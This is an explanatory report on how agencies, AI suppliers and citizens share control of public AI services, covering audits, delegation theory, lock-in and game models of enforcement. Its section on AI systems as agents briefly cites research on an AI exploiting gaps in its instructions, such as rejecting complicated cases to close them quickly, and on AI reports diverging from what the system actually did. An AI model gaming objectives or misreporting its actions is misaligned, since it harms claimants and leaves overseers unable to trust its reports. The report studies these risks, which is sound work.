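# How governments, companies and citizens share control of public-facing AI services

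## The three parties and what each wants from a public AI service

A public-facing AI service is an AI system that members of the public deal with directly, or that helps decide what a public body does for them or to them. Examples include a tax authority's chatbot and a program that ranks benefit claims by their risk of fraud, although claimants may never learn that the program exists. Three parties have a stake in each service. The agency is the public body that runs the service, whether or not it built the system. The supplier is the company that builds, sells or operates the system for the agency. Citizens are the people who use the service or are affected by it, including residents who are not nationals or cannot vote. A service is still public when the work is contracted out, and *AI-Driven Innovation and Collaboration in Public Services* (Chaves, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) includes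 services that private organisations provide under public contract.

Governments, companies and citizens often want different things from a public AI service. How they share control affects whether a government adopts the service, who checks it and who is accountable when it fails.

### Three types of service

Services that answer questions usually have the lowest stakes. In 2023 Greece launched mAigov, an assistant that helps people navigate more than 1,300 digital services. It has answered over 1.6 million queries, according to the OECD overview *Public services*. A wrong answer may lead to a wasted trip or an incorrect tax return.

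Other services sort requests, route them to an office or check the papers that came with them. Liang, Sheng and colleagues' *AI for the Next Generation of Public Services* gives the example of Singapore's OneService chatbot, which takes more than 500,000 queries a year, from noise complaints to road repairs. If it sends a complaint to the wrong office, the citizen can usually tell because the problem hasn't been fixed.

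The stakes are highest when systems help decide who receives support or whom an agency investigates. Sweden's employment services, another example from the OECD overview, use decision-support tools to help allocate support among jobseekers. An error in such a system can leave someone without an income, and that person may have no way of knowing that software played a part.

The types of service overlap. If a chatbot built to answer questions wrongly tells someone that she does not qualify for a benefit, and she never applies, it has in effect decided her claim.

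### What each party wants

Agencies mostly want to do the same work faster and for less money. An OECD official told eolas Magazine that 57% of 200 government uses of AI the OECD analysed in 2025 aimed to automate, streamline or tailor services. Half of OECD countries say they adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings. Yet the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that only 10 of 36 countries had studied the impact of any particular use, before or after introducing it, so hoped-for savings seem to influence these decisions considerably.

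Governments also want political credit for AI services, but fear of blame makes them cautious. When Canada's revenue minister, Diane Lebouthillier, introduced a tax chatbot called Charlie in February 2020, she promised it would help Canadians navigate the tax system, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The think tank Brookings interviewed technologists from eight US federal agencies for *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The report describes a risk-averse culture in which White House directives gave staff "cover" to experiment.

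Suppliers want revenue, renewal of the contract, data that can improve the product, and secrecy about how the product works. Companies seldom write this down, so the evidence is indirect. The OECD warns that without strong purchasing guidance, contracts may fail to settle data and intellectual property rights, auditability and exit arrangements. Each of those gaps suits the supplier. An agency with no exit arrangement finds it costly to leave, which is what "lock-in" means, and an agency with no right to audit cannot readily learn what the supplier knows about the system's faults. (Economists call this a principal-agent problem: one party hands a task to another that has its own aims and better information.)

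Citizens want correct decisions, a service they can reach and use, privacy, a human to talk to, and a remedy when something goes wrong. Many are not confident of getting these. In the 2025 survey behind the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% of people were confident that government AI would bring better-tailored services, but only 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, 35% that treatment would be fair, and 32% that agencies would protect their personal information. Up to a quarter of answers were neutral or "do not know", so some of the low confidence is probably due to unfamiliarity.

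People's preference for a human is fairly persistent. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked British participants to choose between a public servant and an AI program for welfare decisions, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average answer was 45.4 even when the two were equally fast and accurate. As for remedies, a tax lawyer quoted by the Canadian broadcaster CJME said Canadians have no legal recourse if they file their taxes wrongly after bad advice from the tax agency's call centre.

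Published performance figures tend to measure what the agency wants more than what the citizen wants. Liang and colleagues report that 90% of OneService cases get an answer within 48 hours, and the OECD reports that Iceland's chatbot Askur handles 90% of citizens' correspondence. Neither figure measures how often people got the right answer.

### Disagreement inside each party

Charlie's later history shows that "the government" is not a single actor. In 2025 the office of Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, asked the chatbot six tax questions and got two accurate answers, while other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately, iPhone in Canada reported. Six questions is a very small test, and the agency's human staff did not obviously do better. Hogan's auditors also phoned the contact centres and found that 17% of answers to individual tax questions were accurate, according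 to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres*. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible, accepted the report but argued that Canadians get timely, accurate information from the agency, according to CJME.

Managers had different priorities. The auditors found that the agency seemed more concerned with whether call-centre staff kept to their shift and break schedules than with whether their answers were accurate and complete. That gives frontline workers little reason to spend ten extra minutes getting an answer right.

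Suppliers differ at least as much. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the AI uses that US federal agencies reported for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A company of that size sells much the same product to everyone and can absorb the loss of one agency. A small specialist firm may depend on a single contract, which gives the agency more leverage but also makes it worry that the firm will go out of business. Governments also consult large firms somewhat more often. Of the 33 OECD countries with a strategy for AI in government, 29 consulted established industry while writing it and 22 consulted start-ups and other small technology firms.

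Among citizens, the division that matters most for welfare systems is between people who claim benefits and people who only pay for them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) studied 3,249 people in the United States and Britain and found claimants less willing to accept AI in welfare decisions. The gap was modest, just under six points out of 100 in the 2024 version of the study, but claimants were less willing at every combination of speed and accuracy the researchers tried. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants made up a fifth of the representative US sample, so an agency that designs its system around average opinion will mostly be following people who have less at stake.

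### Buyer, operator and regulator at once

Governments make the rules for AI, and they also buy, operate and sometimes develop it. A private bank, by contrast, answers to an outside regulator and can lose customers if it installs a bad chatbot.

The White House budget office requires US federal agencies to follow minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, those where AI is the principal basis for a decision or action. The agencies judge which of their uses meet that test. In 110 cases they recorded a use as presumed high-impact and then determined that it was not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the previous administration's rules, thought it would be much easier to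 determine whether AI was part of the decision process at all. Brookings found that, of the uses in operation that agencies did classify as high-impact, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about risk. Those uses may still have had safeguards, but an outsider has no way to tell.

Citizens usually cannot switch to another provider. A country has one tax authority, and someone who needs unemployment benefit cannot choose a better office. Dissatisfied citizens can only complain, sue or vote, and some of the people affected have no vote.

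### Adoption, oversight and accountability

Power over a service changes hands during its life, so it helps to separate three stages.

Adoption is the decision to buy or build a system and put it to use, and on what terms. The agency holds the formal power because it signs the contract, but suppliers do much to shape what is on offer. Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses whose developers are on record. Only 21 of 36 OECD countries give their agencies central support for buying AI. Citizens have a weak position at this stage, since just half of OECD countries say they base AI investment decisions on what citizens need or ask for.

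Oversight means checking the system before launch and while it runs. Much of the practical power now belongs to whoever has the test results, the logs and the staff who understand the model, and that is often the supplier. An agency can demand access if its contract allows it and its staff know what to ask for. The OECD found that 14 of 36 countries required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 conducted audits afterwards. Six had an open algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems that authorities use. These figures cover 2023 and 2024, and some countries have since tightened their rules. In late 2025, for example, Australia made impact assessments compulsory for certain uses.

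Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Auditors, courts and legislatures hold most of this power, and the agency usually has to face them because it is the body the public knows. Citizens can start the process only if they have somewhere to complain, and 8 of the 36 countries had a feedback or complaint mechanism for government AI. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that the United Nations' 2026 survey of digital government stressed that public officials must retain responsibility for decisions. That is difficult when only the supplier can explain what the system did.

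### Agreed terms and imposed terms

Two services can look identical even though their terms were set in very different ways. The parties may have coordinated, meaning they found terms that each of them can accept, or one party may have set the terms while the rest complied because they had no better option. France came close to coordination with its own workforce when talks with civil-service unions helped shape the government's commitments on how it would introduce AI.

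An AI supplier can set conditions on how a government uses its product, but a large enough buyer can end the contract rather than accept them. In a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, an AI company, each side tried to impose its terms on the other. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to drop their contracts with the company and stop using its software, as Government Executive reported in April 2026.

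Citizens rarely have that choice, so usage figures are hard to interpret. People who chose to speak to an agent at Canada's tax agency waited 31 minutes on average in 2024–25, and only 18% got through within 15 minutes. If someone turns to the chatbot after half an hour on hold, her use of it is weak evidence that she accepts it.

### How widely governments use AI services

In the broadest official comparison, the OECD found that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of central government. Germany and the United States did not take part.

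| Area of central government | Countries using AI, 2023 edition | Countries using AI, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The relevant row is public services, where a country with a single chatbot counts the same as a country with hundreds. Many projects also never leave the pilot phase (OECD, 2025).

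In April 2026, the White House budget office published an inventory of 3,611 federal uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 are high-impact. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% over 2024, while FedScoop and Brookings put it at about 70%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. About half of the entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many of them are back-office tools that citizens never encounter.

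Surveys of public employees produce higher numbers, but they measure employees' own use of AI. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), sponsored by Google, an AI supplier, reports that over 70% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries use AI and 18% think their governments use it effectively. Much of this use is summarising documents. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (September 2026) reports that, in a survey of governments in 60 economies, individual staff using AI for ad hoc tasks accounted for 44% of internal AI use.

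### The kinds of evidence

Research on how the three parties share control draws on six kinds of evidence, each useful for different purposes. Theory, including game models, can show what self-interested parties would do under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in any real city. Experiments such as the one by Dong and colleagues can isolate a cause because the researchers vary one feature at random, but participants are judging an imagined decision that has no consequences for them. Surveys and usage records cover far more people and show what they say and how often they click, but not whether they had an alternative.

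Studies of government purchasing give the closest view of the bargain between agency and supplier, though confidentiality limits what researchers can see. Case reports, including audits like the Canadian one, can trace a failure step by step, but they are a poor guide to how often services fail because investigators mostly study disasters rather than quiet successes. Legal and compliance records show which duties exist and which forms agencies filled in, but it usually takes an auditor or a court to find out whether anyone acted on the forms.

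## What the theory of delegation and contracts predicts

Economists and political scientists use principal-agent theory to work out how far an agent, who carries out a task, will stray from the aims of the principal, who assigned it, and what the principal can do about it. In a public AI service, most parties are both principals and agents, because they pass on work that others have given them.

### The chain of delegation

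Citizens elect officials, officials give an agency its task and budget, the agency hires a supplier, and the supplier builds or adapts an AI system. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) treats parliamentary government as a system of delegation and accountability, so the theory applies to ministers as well as contractors.

| Link | What the principal cannot readily see | Who can sanction whom |
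|---|---|---|
| Citizens to elected officials | Why officials chose the system and how closely they supervise it | Voters can remove officials at an election |
| Elected officials to agency | What the service is worth and whether the agency checks it | Ministers and legislators can cut budgets, replace managers or hold hearings |
| Agency to supplier | The system's weaknesses and which tests the supplier ran | The agency can withhold payment, claim penalties or refuse to renew |
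| Supplier to AI system | How the system reaches an output and what it will do in unfamiliar cases | The supplier can retrain, restrict or switch off the system, but cannot punish it |

Voters can sanction ministers, who can sanction the agency, which can sanction the supplier. A claimant who loses a benefit because of a software fault usually has no contract with the supplier, so she has to go through the agency or the officials above it. If voters, ministers and the agency each acted independently on half of known failures, the supplier would face consequences for one in eight. Courts and ombudsmen are valuable partly because they let people bypass some of these steps, especially residents who cannot vote.

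*Delegated Contracting* (2025) models the middle of the chain, where a legislature lets an expert agency buy on its behalf. The agency knows better than the legislature what a purchase is worth, but it may overspend or favor the supplier. The legislature cannot deal with the supplier directly, but it can limit the contracts that the agency may offer. A law requiring audit rights in every AI contract would be one such limit.

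### Hidden information, hidden action and incomplete contracts

Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, a supplier may know before it signs that its chatbot does badly with people writing in a second language. Hidden action is something the agent does without the principal seeing it, such as skipping tests after signing. Careful selection helps with hidden information, but hidden action calls for monitoring. Strøm argues that parliamentary government may be particularly good at avoiding the wrong agent but is "a less certain cure" for misconduct by an agent already in place. By analogy, vetting a supplier thoroughly at the start will do little to prevent neglect in the third year of the contract.

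Contracts are incomplete, meaning they cannot cover every situation that may arise, so better information would not solve everything. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, assume that the government can see what its contractor does but cannot prove it to an outsider such as a court. If the government could write a complete contract, they point out, it could get the same result from a contractor as from its own employees, so the choice between them matters only because of what the contract leaves out.

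### Why contractors cut quality that the contract does not specify

In the model, a manager runs a facility, such as a prison, for a fixed price. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which yields improvements worth *β(i)* after their own costs. Neither kind of change breaches the contract. Whoever controls the facility decides on changes that the contract does not mention.

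More cost-cutting benefits society until *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, where the savings from one more unit of effort, minus the lost quality, equal the cost of that effort. A private contractor keeps the savings and bears none of the loss in quality, so he cuts costs too far, until *c′(e) = 1*. To be paid for an improvement, he must bargain with the government. They split the gain equally, so he puts too little effort into improvements, stopping at *½β′(i) = 1*.

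A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change, so he takes lost quality into account. But the government can also replace him and keep part of the gains from his idea. If *λ* is the share of the gains that depends on his staying, he chooses his effort on each kind of change so that *(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1* and *(λ/2)β′ = 1*. He puts too little effort into both. The contractor always costs less, and the quality of his service may be higher or lower.

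Hart and colleagues find that keeping a service in-house is clearly better when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much incentive as contractors to make them. Corruption in purchasing strengthens the case for in-house provision, while patronage and powerful public-sector unions weaken it. On this basis they favour contractors for refuse collection and public provision for foreign policy, and they see a reasonable case for keeping prisons public.

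AI services meet these conditions only in part. A chatbot that gives out opening hours is closer to refuse collection, since mistakes do limited damage and an agency can sample the answers. A system that helps decide benefit claims can do far more damage, and claimants often cannot tell that anything went wrong. Hart and colleagues make a similar point about patients, who often do not know when a hospital has withheld care to save money. But improvements matter a great deal in AI, and few agencies can reward their engineers as a company can, so the formal result gives no clear answer for benefit decisions.

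Their argument favours public control of these systems for two other reasons. First, if a private company ran foreign policy, the government would have to pay it for every change of course. An agency that relied on a private supplier would be in much the same position whenever parliament amended the benefit rules. Second, the government may not fully enforce its contracts. At a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor told guards not to share information with the government officials on site, and the government did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

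However, an agency does not have to choose one arrangement for the whole service. In this theory, control over changes matters more than ownership of the equipment. An agency could buy a general-purpose model and still run its own tests, set the rules for decisions and keep the right to switch the system off. This is probably what the theory recommends for high-stakes services.

### A worked example: the skipped tests

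Suppose a supplier earns a fixed fee of 100 a year, which is also what the full service costs, including a normal profit. By skipping tests it saves 20, and the resulting errors cost citizens 60. Society is 40 worse off. (Hart and colleagues assume that savings at least cover the lost quality, so this is a harsher case than theirs.)

If the agency has a 10% chance of detecting the skipped tests, a penalty of 200 costs the supplier 20 on average, which is what it saved. Only a penalty above 200, twice the annual fee, deters it. If the contract caps liability at the annual fee, the expected penalty is 10 and skipping the tests still pays. If the supplier only has to compensate citizens for their losses of 60, the expected penalty is 6. Even a penalty above 200 may not deter a small firm, because one with assets of 150 cannot pay more than that.

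More checking would allow a smaller penalty. Suppose an audit costing 15 raises the chance of detection to 25%, so that any penalty above 80 is enough. Society avoids a loss of 40 and spends 15 on the audit, so it gains 25. But the agency pays the 15 out of its own budget, while the loss of 60 falls on others. It may not carry out the audit unless ministers, courts or voters give it a reason to.

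Competition for the contract can make matters worse. With liability capped at 100, a bidder that plans to skip the tests has costs of 80 plus an expected penalty of 10. It can bid 90, while an honest rival cannot bid below 100. An agency that chooses the lowest price will therefore pick the bidder that plans to skip the tests.

### Lock-in and the price at renewal

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that a buyer faces switching costs when it has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another. For an AI service, this could mean retraining staff, connecting a new system to the case files and testing everything again. Suppose this work costs the agency 80.

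If a rival offers the service for 100 at renewal and switching would cost the agency another 80, the current supplier can charge just under 180 and keep the contract. In the basic model in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the renewal price is the rival's cost plus the switching cost.

In the same model, suppliers foresee this future profit and compete for it by cutting the first price by 80, to 20. The agency then pays 20 and later 180, or 200 in all, the same as it would have paid without switching costs. If agencies received such discounts, lock-in would cost them nothing overall. Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse, partly because suppliers may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of discounts. The agency in the example paid the full 100 at the start, so its total is 280.

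Klemperer reports that suppliers earn higher profits in most theoretical models when switching is costly, but that there is little convincing empirical evidence. Greenstein (1993) studied US federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s and found that agencies tended to buy again from the same vendor, even after allowing for other influences on the match between agency and vendor.

A supplier can also exploit lock-in by lowering quality. It could keep the price at 100 and let the service lose up to 80 in value before the agency had reason to leave. Lock-in also weakens the agency's threat to leave. Even if the agency could prove that the supplier skipped the tests, leaving would spare citizens a loss of 60 but cost the agency 80, so it would probably stay. The penalty clause may still work.

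*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) argues that delegation becomes harder to reverse as governments replace their own administrative capacity with automated systems. If the agency dismisses the staff who used to do the work and its switching cost rises to 150, the supplier can ask for almost 250.

### Testing the remedies

An agency can pay by outcome, using a modest bonus instead of a huge penalty. Suppose it checks a random sample of decisions and pays the supplier a bonus if few enough are wrong. A supplier that runs its tests earns the bonus 90% of the time, and one that skips them earns it 40% of the time. Skipping the tests therefore costs the supplier half the bonus on average. If skipping saves the supplier 20, any bonus above 40 deters it from doing so, and the agency can lower the fixed fee to pay for the bonus.

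The effect of outcome payments depends on what the agency measures. If it pays for a high containment rate, the share of chatbot contacts that never reach a person, the company may earn as much from a confident wrong answer as from a right one. Hart and colleagues assume that the government cannot verify quality at all, which rules out paying for quality. Outcome payments therefore work only where the government can verify quality, as it probably can for factual questions with known answers.

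Under shared ownership, the supplier would need the agency's consent to drop the tests. A saving of 20 cannot compensate citizens for a loss of 60, so an agency that fully represents them would refuse. But if the agency gives citizens' losses less than a third of the weight it gives its own money, it and the supplier can split the saving at citizens' expense. A half share in the software may also not help the agency much if only the supplier's engineers can run it. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains that when an asset is productive only with one particular party, owning it gives nobody else any power.

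Building the system in-house removes the supplier's profit from skipping tests and its power to charge 180. In the example, this is worthwhile if the public version costs less than 140, because the cheap version costs 80 to run and causes 60 in damage. But an agency short of money may skip the tests itself, again if it counts citizens' losses at less than a third of their full value. The agency may also come to depend on one engineer who understands the system and can bargain much as a supplier would.

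Open code can lower the renewal price. If another firm can take over the software and the switching cost falls to 30, the current supplier can ask for only 130. But the code does not show which tests nobody ran, so the agency would also have to publish the test results. Getting open systems adopted is also difficult. Klemperer argues that markets favour proprietary technology because its owner has a reason to promote it, for example with low initial prices, while an open alternative may have no sponsor. The argument relies on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that these effects matter so much.

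In the example, the best affordable combination is a bonus above 40, based on sampled decisions, and rights to the code. The supplier then runs the tests, and its renewal price stays below 130.

### The case for outsourcing

Agencies hire suppliers for knowledge that the agencies lack. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a principal can never completely check an agent chosen for specialised knowledge. But a public team without that knowledge could run every test it knew of and still produce a worse service than a supplier that skimped on some of the work.

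Scale is probably the strongest argument. Suppose ten agencies use the same system and one round of tests covers them all, at a total cost of 20, or 2 per agency. If each agency has an independent 10% chance of detecting that the supplier skipped the tests, the chance that at least one does is 65%, and a penalty of about 31 is enough to deter the supplier from skipping them. This works only if the agencies tell one another what they find. Sharing a system also means that a failure would affect all ten agencies at once.

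Competition can in principle solve the quality problem completely. Hart and colleagues show that private suppliers have the right incentives when customers can judge quality and choose among many competitors. Citizens dealing with a tax authority have no such choice, so the agency has to choose for them, which requires it to recognise good work and be able to change suppliers. Hart and colleagues add that governments could also switch between competing public teams, so competition does not automatically favour private provision. Outsourcing looks best for standard products such as translation or speech transcription, where an agency can compare results directly and replace a supplier.

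### Whether an AI system can be an agent

Principal-agent theory normally assumes that agents pursue their own interests, and an AI system has none in the usual sense. Wuttke and colleagues still argue that the theory's six standard assumptions apply to government AI. They replace self-interest with "functional misalignment", meaning that biased training data or badly defined objectives can lead to results the government did not want. Other assumptions fit less well than they suggest. The theory assumes a single, unified principal, but ministers, managers and auditors often disagree. It also assumes that the principal can dictate terms, although Wuttke and colleagues accept that dependence on vendors limits this. They also ran a survey experiment on how citizens react to such loss of control.

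The same mismatch can arise from instructions alone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, since neither can specify everything people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that AI agents make this old problem worse because they search systematically and can exploit whatever the instructions omit. For example, a system told to close cases quickly might learn to reject the complicated ones.

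AI systems also differ from human agents in ways that make oversight harder. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an artificial agent can change after delegation, so a government agency may end up running a different version from the one it approved. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a user who can see what an AI system reports but not what it did. The paper treats the company that trained the system as a hidden second principal. In a public service, that company may be a developer with whom the agency has no contract.

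The usual ways of controlling agents don't all work equally well on AI systems. Kolt doubts that pay or punishment can steer a system that does not value money or freedom. Programming it to care about its own money could create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. Often the problem is competence rather than motivation. Limits on what the system can do don't depend on its motives. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use "action control" to mean rules, applied when a system acts, on what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Kolt warns that monitoring becomes expensive when systems act at great speed and scale.

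It therefore makes sense to treat an AI system as an agent when asking what it might do unseen, but not when deciding whom to penalise. A leading restatement of US agency law, published in 2006, similarly describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some legal scholars disagree, and the restatement limits its claim to programs "at present". In the example, however, the supplier saved 20 by skipping the tests, and a penalty above 200 can deter only the supplier.

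## Game models of governments, suppliers and citizens

Principal-agent theory mostly deals with one principal and one agent at a time, but the parties to a public AI service react to one another. If citizens stop using a service, the supplier may earn less and the agency has less reason to check it. Without checks, the service may get worse and drive more citizens away. Researchers study such feedback with evolutionary games, models in which groups gradually copy whichever strategy works better given what the other groups do, without having to work out the best strategy in advance.

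### How an evolutionary game works

Suppose a share *x* of users trust an AI system and the rest do not. The replicator equation describes how fast that share changes:

*dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from trusting − payoff from not trusting)*

The share of users who trust, *x*, rises if trusting has the higher payoff and falls if it has the lower one. The term *x(1 − x)* is there because copying needs both someone to copy and someone who has not yet switched. If the payoff from trusting is 2 higher than the payoff from not trusting, *x* grows at a rate of 0.18 when 10% of users trust, 0.5 when half do and only 0.02 when 99% do.

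A model with three groups has three of these equations, and the payoffs in each depend on what the other two groups do. Modellers look for combinations of shares that stay constant, then check whether the system returns to them after a small disturbance. If it does, the combination is stable, and modellers treat it as a prediction of where the groups may end up. When there are several stable combinations, where the groups end up depends on the starting shares.

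### The baseline: why nobody enforces the rules

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest model of this kind for AI, though it covers AI markets in general rather than public services. Users either trust and use an AI system or avoid it. Suppliers ("creators" in the paper) either build safely or cut corners. Regulators either enforce the rules or don't, to save effort.

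A user gains *b* from a safe system and *eb* from an unsafe one. The fraction *e* is negative when an unsafe system does harm. A supplier earns *s* when someone uses its product, pays *c* to make the product safe, and loses *u* if a regulator catches it selling an unsafe one. A regulator receives funding *f* when people use AI (from taxes on sales, for example), pays *k* to enforce the rules, and pays a further *v* each time it punishes someone.

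| User | Supplier | Regulator | User's payoff | Supplier's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | *b* | *s − c* | *f − k* |
| Trusts | Safe | Does not | *b* | *s − c* | *f* |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | *eb* | *s − u* | *f − k − v* |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Does not | *eb* | *s* | *f* |
| Stays away | Safe | Enforces | 0 | *−c* | *−k* |
| Stays away | Safe | Does not | 0 | *−c* | 0 |
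| Stays away | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | *−k* |
| Stays away | Unsafe | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of suppliers who build safely and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. A trusting user meets a safe supplier with probability *y* and an unsafe one with probability *1 − y*, so using the system pays if

*y + e(1 − y) > 0.*

If *e*, the user's payoff from an unsafe system, is positive, people use AI even when it is unsafe because it is better than nothing. If *e* is −1, an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, so more than half of suppliers must be safe for people to benefit on average from using AI.

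For suppliers, the sales revenue cancels out, because a trusting user buys the product whether or not it is safe. Only the fine is left, and a supplier faces it only when a user has bought the product and the regulator is enforcing. Building safely therefore pays if

*uxz > c.*

Alalawi and colleagues mostly use a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5. With those values, if everyone uses AI, more than a third of regulators have to enforce the rules before safe AI is more profitable than unsafe AI.

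Regulators receive their funding whether or not they enforce. The difference between enforcing and not enforcing is

*−k − x(1 − y)v,*

which is negative whatever the numbers are. Enforcement never pays, so *z* falls towards zero. Suppliers then have no fine to fear, and *y* falls too. In the end, users either all use unsafe AI (if *e* is positive) or all avoid it (if *e* is negative). Raising the fine does not help, because there is nobody left to impose it.

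### Paying regulators to catch offenders

One remedy is for the government to pay a regulator a reward *w* for each unsafe supplier it catches. Enforcement then pays if

*x(1 − y)(w − v) > k.*

If the reward is 3, the punishment cost is 1, the enforcement cost is 0.5 and everyone uses AI, the regulator gains a net 2 from each unsafe supplier it meets, so the condition becomes *2(1 − y) > 0.5*. The regulator therefore benefits from enforcing only when more than a quarter of suppliers are unsafe. At 40% unsafe, an enforcing regulator is 0.3 better off than one that does nothing, and at 10% it is 0.3 worse off.

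Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe suppliers can produce a cycle. When many suppliers are unsafe, regulators start enforcing the rules, and once more than a third of them do, suppliers switch to safe products. Regulators then have few offenders to catch, so they lose interest in enforcement, and suppliers go back to selling unsafe products. Alalawi and colleagues found cycles like this in their simulations. In other runs, depending on the starting shares and on *e*, trust never developed and regulators did not enforce the rules.

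In these equations, a larger fine lets regulators enforce less but leaves the average share of unsafe suppliers unchanged. Each share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the incentives that raise and lower it must cancel on average. With the numbers above and everyone using AI, an average of a quarter of suppliers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. If the government doubles the fine to 3, the average share of unsafe suppliers stays at a quarter, and the share of enforcing regulators drops to a sixth. To reduce the number of unsafe suppliers, the government would have to change what regulators earn. Raising their reward from 3 to 5, for instance, cuts the average unsafe share to an eighth.

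### Letting users judge the regulator

In the other remedy, users know the regulator's record and use AI only if the regulator is doing its job. A lax regulator then loses its funding, because that funding depends on people using AI. Enforcement pays if

*fx + (w − v)x(1 − y) > k.*

Suppose the funding is 4, as Alalawi and colleagues assume, the other costs stay the same and there is no reward. If everyone is willing to trust a good regulator and every supplier is safe, enforcement is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If every supplier is unsafe, it is still worth 2.5. Regulators therefore keep enforcing even when every supplier is safe, so suppliers keep building safely and the cycle stops.

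This remedy has weaknesses too. If enforcement costs 5, which might be realistic for a system that is hard to test, a regulator with funding of 4 loses money even when all users trust it. Conditional trust can then reduce the use of AI, since people give up systems that would have benefited them somewhat. It is also hard to get started, because when enforcement costs 0.5 and all suppliers are safe, more than an eighth of users must be willing to trust before the funding covers the cost. Users also have to know the regulator's record, so Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering models and publishing which evaluations cover which systems.

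### When citizens cannot refuse

Alalawi and colleagues assume throughout that users can decline to use a service, but many citizens dealing with a tax authority or a benefits office cannot. The paper does not cover this case, but its equations can be adapted to it by inference. The agency takes the regulator's place, since it is supposed to check its supplier, and *x* is fixed at 1, because everyone has to use the service.

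When citizens cannot leave, the penalty of withheld trust disappears. The agency gets its funding whether or not it checks the supplier, as in the baseline, so it gains nothing by checking and the supplier has no reason to build safely. Citizens also do worse than in the market version, where people stopped using unsafe AI if it was harmful and ended up with zero. With *b* at 4 and *e* at −1, a citizen who cannot leave ends up with −4.

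In practice some citizens can refuse, for example by going to a counter that is still open. Suppose that a share *q* of them can, that they stay away if the agency has a bad record, and that the agency's funding falls in proportion. Checking then pays if

*qf > k + (1 − y)v.*

With the same numbers as before and no reward, checking is worthwhile for the agency only if *q*, the share of citizens who can refuse, exceeds an eighth when all suppliers are safe and three-eighths when all are unsafe. If a quarter of citizens can refuse, checking is worthwhile only while more than half of suppliers are safe. Refusal at that level can keep a mostly safe system safe, but it can't fix a mostly unsafe one. An agency that closes its counters and phone lines to save money may therefore remove one of its own reasons to check the supplier, because fewer citizens can then refuse the AI service. This effect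 disappears if the agency's budget doesn't depend on how many people use the service.

Agencies then need another reason to check, such as a penalty from an outside body for failing to do so. If an auditor has a 25% chance of noticing the neglect, the penalty must be above 2 when all suppliers are safe and above 6 when all are unsafe. Some models of other policy areas include such a penalty. In *Can energy saving and emission reduction policies promote green transformation*, a model of Chinese industry, the central government may hold local governments accountable for loose supervision and gives financial support to strict ones.

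### Repeated use and the cost of checking

People often use the same system many times and learn from experience. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a decision to check less often. Some of their users always adopt the system and some never do. Others check every time and stop using it once they find it unsafe. Another group checks every time until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. Some users become distrustful in the same gradual way. The model represents regulators only as a fixed penalty for unsafe suppliers, not as players.

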